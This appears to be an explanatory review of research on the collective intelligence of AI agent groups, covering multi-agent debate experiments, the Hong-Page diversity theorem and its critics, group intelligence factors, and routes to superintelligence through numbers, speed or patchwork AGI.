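Debate did not help with the science questions, because every agent already had all the information. In the decision tasks, the facts everyone knew pointed to a wrong option, and each agent held private facts as well. Debaters tended to pass on conclusions they had drawn from incomplete facts. Agents that passed on the facts themselves did far better.

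But a single agent that received all the facts and had the same token budget got 94.2 percent right. The group's lead of 1.7 points is about one task out of 65. Cooperation made up for splitting the facts and added little beyond that, which is roughly what we would expect from the simulation argument. With the long documents, the group overcame a real limit on what one agent could read, although a model with a larger context window might not need a group.

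In another experiment, identical agents could each read only one message but could give this allowance away. Letting them give it away raised the group's accuracy from 49.6 to 67.7 percent. In about a third of the runs, one agent collected enough allowances to read every fact, which in effect turned the group into one well-informed agent. To do this, the agents used as many tokens as about 21 independent agents, around two-thirds of them for coordination. Of the five other models tested, four never produced such a central reader and one rarely did.

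### Can copies of one model benefit from diversity?

Copies of a model can have different information, but they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a model answers 40 percent of questions correctly. If each copy independently has a 40 percent chance on every question, at least one of six copies will be right 95 percent of the time. If the model always gets the same 40 percent right and fails on the rest, six copies are no better than one. Real models fall somewhere in between. He and colleagues also cite research showing that agents that exchange messages tend to side with the majority even when a minority is right.

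People who argue for diverse groups often cite a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. Their problem solvers take turns improving one solution until nobody can improve it further. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, sets out the conditions in detail. In plain words, they are:

- All solvers agree on how good each solution is, and no two solutions are equally good.
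- No solver ever makes a solution worse, and a solver that tries again straight away achieves nothing more.
- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point, and one solver has the highest average score.
- Whenever the group has not reached the best solution, some solver in the pool can improve on what it has.
- The pool has unlimited copies of every solver, and chance decides who joins a group.

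If these conditions hold, with probability one there are two numbers, N₁ and a larger N, for which N₁ randomly chosen solvers do better together than the N₁ individually best of N others. In the cases the proof relies on, those best solvers are all copies of the same solver.

Romaniega gives an example with four solutions, a, b, c and d, worth ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. Each row of this table shows which solution one of three solvers reaches from each starting solution. All three solvers leave d unchanged.

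| Solver | From a | From b | From c | Average value reached alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | stuck | d | 0.75 |
| 2 | stuck | c | stuck | 0.69 |
| 3 | b | stuck | stuck | 0.69 |

A million copies of solver 1 still get stuck at b. Solvers 1 and 2 together always reach d, because solver 1 goes from a to b, solver 2 from b to c, and solver 1 from c to d. Solvers 2 and 3 together never get past c, but their average value is 0.81, which is higher than solver 1's. Romaniega's claim that no group in this example can outperform solver 1 without including it is therefore wrong by average value, which is the measure the theorem uses.

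In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson found that the original theorem was false because it did not rule out ties. In her counterexample, two solutions are equally good. One solver turns the first into the second and another turns it back, so the group never gets any further. Adding the condition about ties fixes this. Her more serious objection was that the repaired theorem "has no mathematical interest and little content". Its conditions already assume that the best solver sometimes gets stuck and that another solver can always continue, so it is no surprise that a large enough mixed group beats copies of the best solver.

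Hong and Page had also run computer simulations in which agents search for high values around a circle. According to *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, diverse teams of middling agents could beat more uniform teams of top performers in these simulations. Thompson thought this was because the members were chosen at random, not because they were diverse. Daniel Kuehn (2017) and Daniel Singer (2019) defended Hong and Page, and Singer argued that diversity explained the result better than random choice did. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* explains that diversity could help because the best individual searchers tend to search in similar ways, so they get stuck in the same places.

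Thompson is right that the theorem adds little to its assumptions, but this doesn't refute the simulations. Whether diversity matters more than ability has to depend on the task. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier research in which diversity mattered more for estimating quantities and ability mattered more for difficult technical problems.

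The theorem also understates the value of AI copies. It assumes that a second copy adds nothing, but a language model chooses its words partly at random, so two copies often try different things, and they can also divide the work. Romaniega makes a similar point by imagining 100 copies of Terence Tao created to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. On Hong and Page's assumptions, the copies would add nothing. Three years later, OpenAI put thousands of copies of one model to work on the same problem and reported success, though nobody has measured how much the extra copies helped.

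Genewein and colleagues observe that groups of AI agents today often gain more from parallel work than from specialisation. An agent's specialism is often superficial because it comes only from a prompt. They consider it an open question how far groups of identical models can achieve more than the sum of what their members achieve alone. Developers could create real specialists by training copies of a model on different experience, then copying each specialist as needed.

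### Does a group have an intelligence of its own?

In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues gave small groups of people a variety of tasks, including puzzles, brainstorming and moral judgements. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at others. *Socially-Minded Intelligence* (Bingley, Haslam and Wiles, 2024) reports that a single statistical factor, which Woolley's team called *c*, accounted for 43 percent of the variation in performance. It is the group equivalent of *g*, the general factor that psychologists find in individual intelligence tests. According to *Superminds Test* (2026), *c* depended more on members' social sensitivity and how they interacted than on their individual ability. For instance, groups did better when members shared speaking turns more equally.

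Other psychologists disputed this. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported in 2017 that members' individual IQ accounted for about 80 percent of the differences between groups in their three studies. The same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data and found only weak support for a general factor. Woolley and colleagues responded in 2021 by analysing 22 studies of more than 1,300 groups. They again found a general factor, and the way a group worked together predicted it better than its members' skill did. Individual skill still mattered, so the original result probably understated its importance.

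Even if *c* is real, it only measures how well groups perform relative to each other. A group could outperform most other groups and still do worse than its own best member.

An experiment by He and colleagues gives more direct evidence that a group's ability can change separately from its members' abilities. They trained a small model on contributions from its own group discussions that had passed an automatic check. Afterwards, the model's agents were no more accurate alone, but their accuracy as a group rose by about 18 percentage points on the same tasks.

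Bingley and colleagues suggest measuring both individuals and groups by how well they achieve specific goals in a wide range of environments. A group counts as an agent in this sense only if its members share goals and act together. Bingley and colleagues also emphasise the ability to switch between working together and alone. For example, survivors of a plane crash on a desert island do better if they can split up to look for food and if one of them can challenge a bad plan.

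### What AI groups can do that human groups cannot

People need years to train a new colleague, but a computer can copy an AI agent together with everything in its memory. Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip. By one estimate, sustaining it takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Increasing the number of AI researchers 20-fold might take hours if the computers were already available, or weeks if someone had to install them. People could also pause the copies, restore them from a backup or shut them down when the work was done.

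Copies of a model can learn from each other more directly than people can. Developers training several copies can average the weight changes computed from each copy's experience and apply the result to all of them. A human expert has to put a lesson into words or demonstrate it, and the student may still misunderstand.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) add that an AI coordinator could deal with every member directly, so a group might need fewer layers of management. But if 10,000 agents each sent a 1,000-token report, the coordinator would have to read ten million tokens. Another advantage is that copies of one model are less likely than people to work against each other.

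### Superintelligence from speed, numbers or quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a system could far exceed human intelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

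A fast enough mind can do the work of a whole group by doing each member's part in turn, but adding members can't always make up for a lack of speed, because some steps have to wait for others. Bostrom compared differences in the quality of intelligence to the gap between people and other animals. No number of chimpanzees would prove a theorem by pooling their efforts. He thought that each kind of superintelligence, whether based on speed, numbers or quality, could eventually build the other two, so the differences might matter mainly at first.

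With today's models, using more agents can sometimes make up for using a weaker model. In experiments by Park and colleagues, a team of five agents solved a game that would otherwise have required a better model. The experiments don't show how far adding agents can replace improving the model.

### General ability assembled from narrower agents

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) questioned whether anyone would need a single superintelligent agent. Companies want AI to do particular jobs, such as translating a document or designing a part. If one AI service develops new ones, the whole collection can take on almost any task, although no single system has general abilities or broad goals.

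Tomašev and colleagues call a similar possibility "patchwork AGI". In their example, one agent receives a request for a financial report. It sends a second agent to find news and company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trends, and then combines the results. None of the four could have written the report alone. The main reason for working this way is that a cheap specialist is good enough for most jobs and the best general model costs too much to use for everything.

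The example is weaker evidence that a group is necessary, because the agents differ mainly in their tools and a single agent with all the tools might produce the same report. Tomašev and colleagues also argued from the limits of individual models, most of which could not manage programming tasks that take a person more than three hours. By May 2026, the research organisation METR estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take a person at least 16 hours about half the time. As single models become more capable, the case for a patchwork depends more on cost.

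A patchwork might also be hard to recognise. General ability could build up gradually as more agents join a network, or appear suddenly when someone introduces a better way to assign tasks. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for groups that routinely solve problems in many subjects that none of their members could solve alone. They would still count such a network as a weaker form of patchwork AGI if it included people hired for narrow tasks, as long as the AI agents set the goals and coordinated the work.

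### Is intelligence always social?

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that intelligence has always depended on interaction between different points of view. A Sumerian scribe who recorded grain deliveries did not understand the economy his records supported, yet the system could do more than he could. They expect AI to develop in the same way, as a society of people and agents instead of one giant mind. An agent with a hard problem might split into copies, give each a different part and merge their results.

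Evans and colleagues find a "society of thought" even inside single models. When DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B reason about a problem, their text often reads like a debate in which different voices question and correct each other. They report that encouraging this made the models more accurate, and that similar behaviour emerges when training rewards only correct answers.

This is good evidence that debate can improve reasoning, but weak evidence that debate needs several agents, because the models play all the parts themselves, consistent with the simulation argument. Evans and colleagues' point that language models learned from the writing of countless people is better supported. It explains how much a single model depends on society, but not how many agents are needed to solve a problem today.

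The network scientist Petter Holme, in his blog post *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, objects to reasoning about AI agents by analogy with human society. He points out that people in groups can also make each other more stupid, and that each additional unit of scientific effort yields less and less. He suggests that humanity's collective intelligence and collective stupidity may now roughly cancel out. If so, agents that learned from human knowledge would reach the same limit. Holme admits that nobody knows whether this is true, but nobody knows whether the optimistic view is true either. He also warns that AI may soon differ so much from people that the analogy is no longer informative.

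Evans and colleagues partly answer the worry about stupidity by proposing to build disagreement and mutual oversight into groups of agents, as courts and constitutions do for people. Cosmos Institute's *Faster Horses* similarly argues that crowds become stupid when people copy each other against their own judgement, and that institutions such as peer review help prevent this. Both arguments suggest that good organisation helps, but they rely on the analogy with human groups. *The more the merrier?* found that large groups of people might not be preferable for complex problems whose correct answers are hard to demonstrate, and good institutions may not be enough to change that. Direct tests of agents, such as those by He and colleagues, avoid the analogy, and so far their results depend heavily on whether the agents have different information.

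### A research field as the yardstick

Genewein and colleagues would call a system superintelligent only if, in virtually every field, it could outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated human experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The system would have to do this in perhaps a tenth of the time.

By this definition, a single superintelligence may consist of millions of copies working in parallel, so a group can qualify as easily as an individual. Genewein and colleagues treat groups of agents as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. The others are larger models with more computing power and data, new kinds of AI, and AI that improves AI. Progress on one route could speed up the others.

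Groups would matter most if individual models stopped improving at around the human level. Genewein and colleagues discuss one possible cause, which they call the abstraction barrier. Today's models learn mainly from concepts that people have already put into words. A model trained only on texts from before Newton would probably never arrive at general relativity, however many texts it had. If models can't form new concepts, each might stay near the human level, but large groups could still outperform any human organisation through numbers and speed.

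Adding more agents would probably not be enough, because a thousand models that lack the concept of a force might all continue to lack it. They would need to observe the world, propose new concepts and test them. A chemical reaction takes just as long with 10,000 agents as with one, although with enough laboratories the agents could try many different reactions at once.
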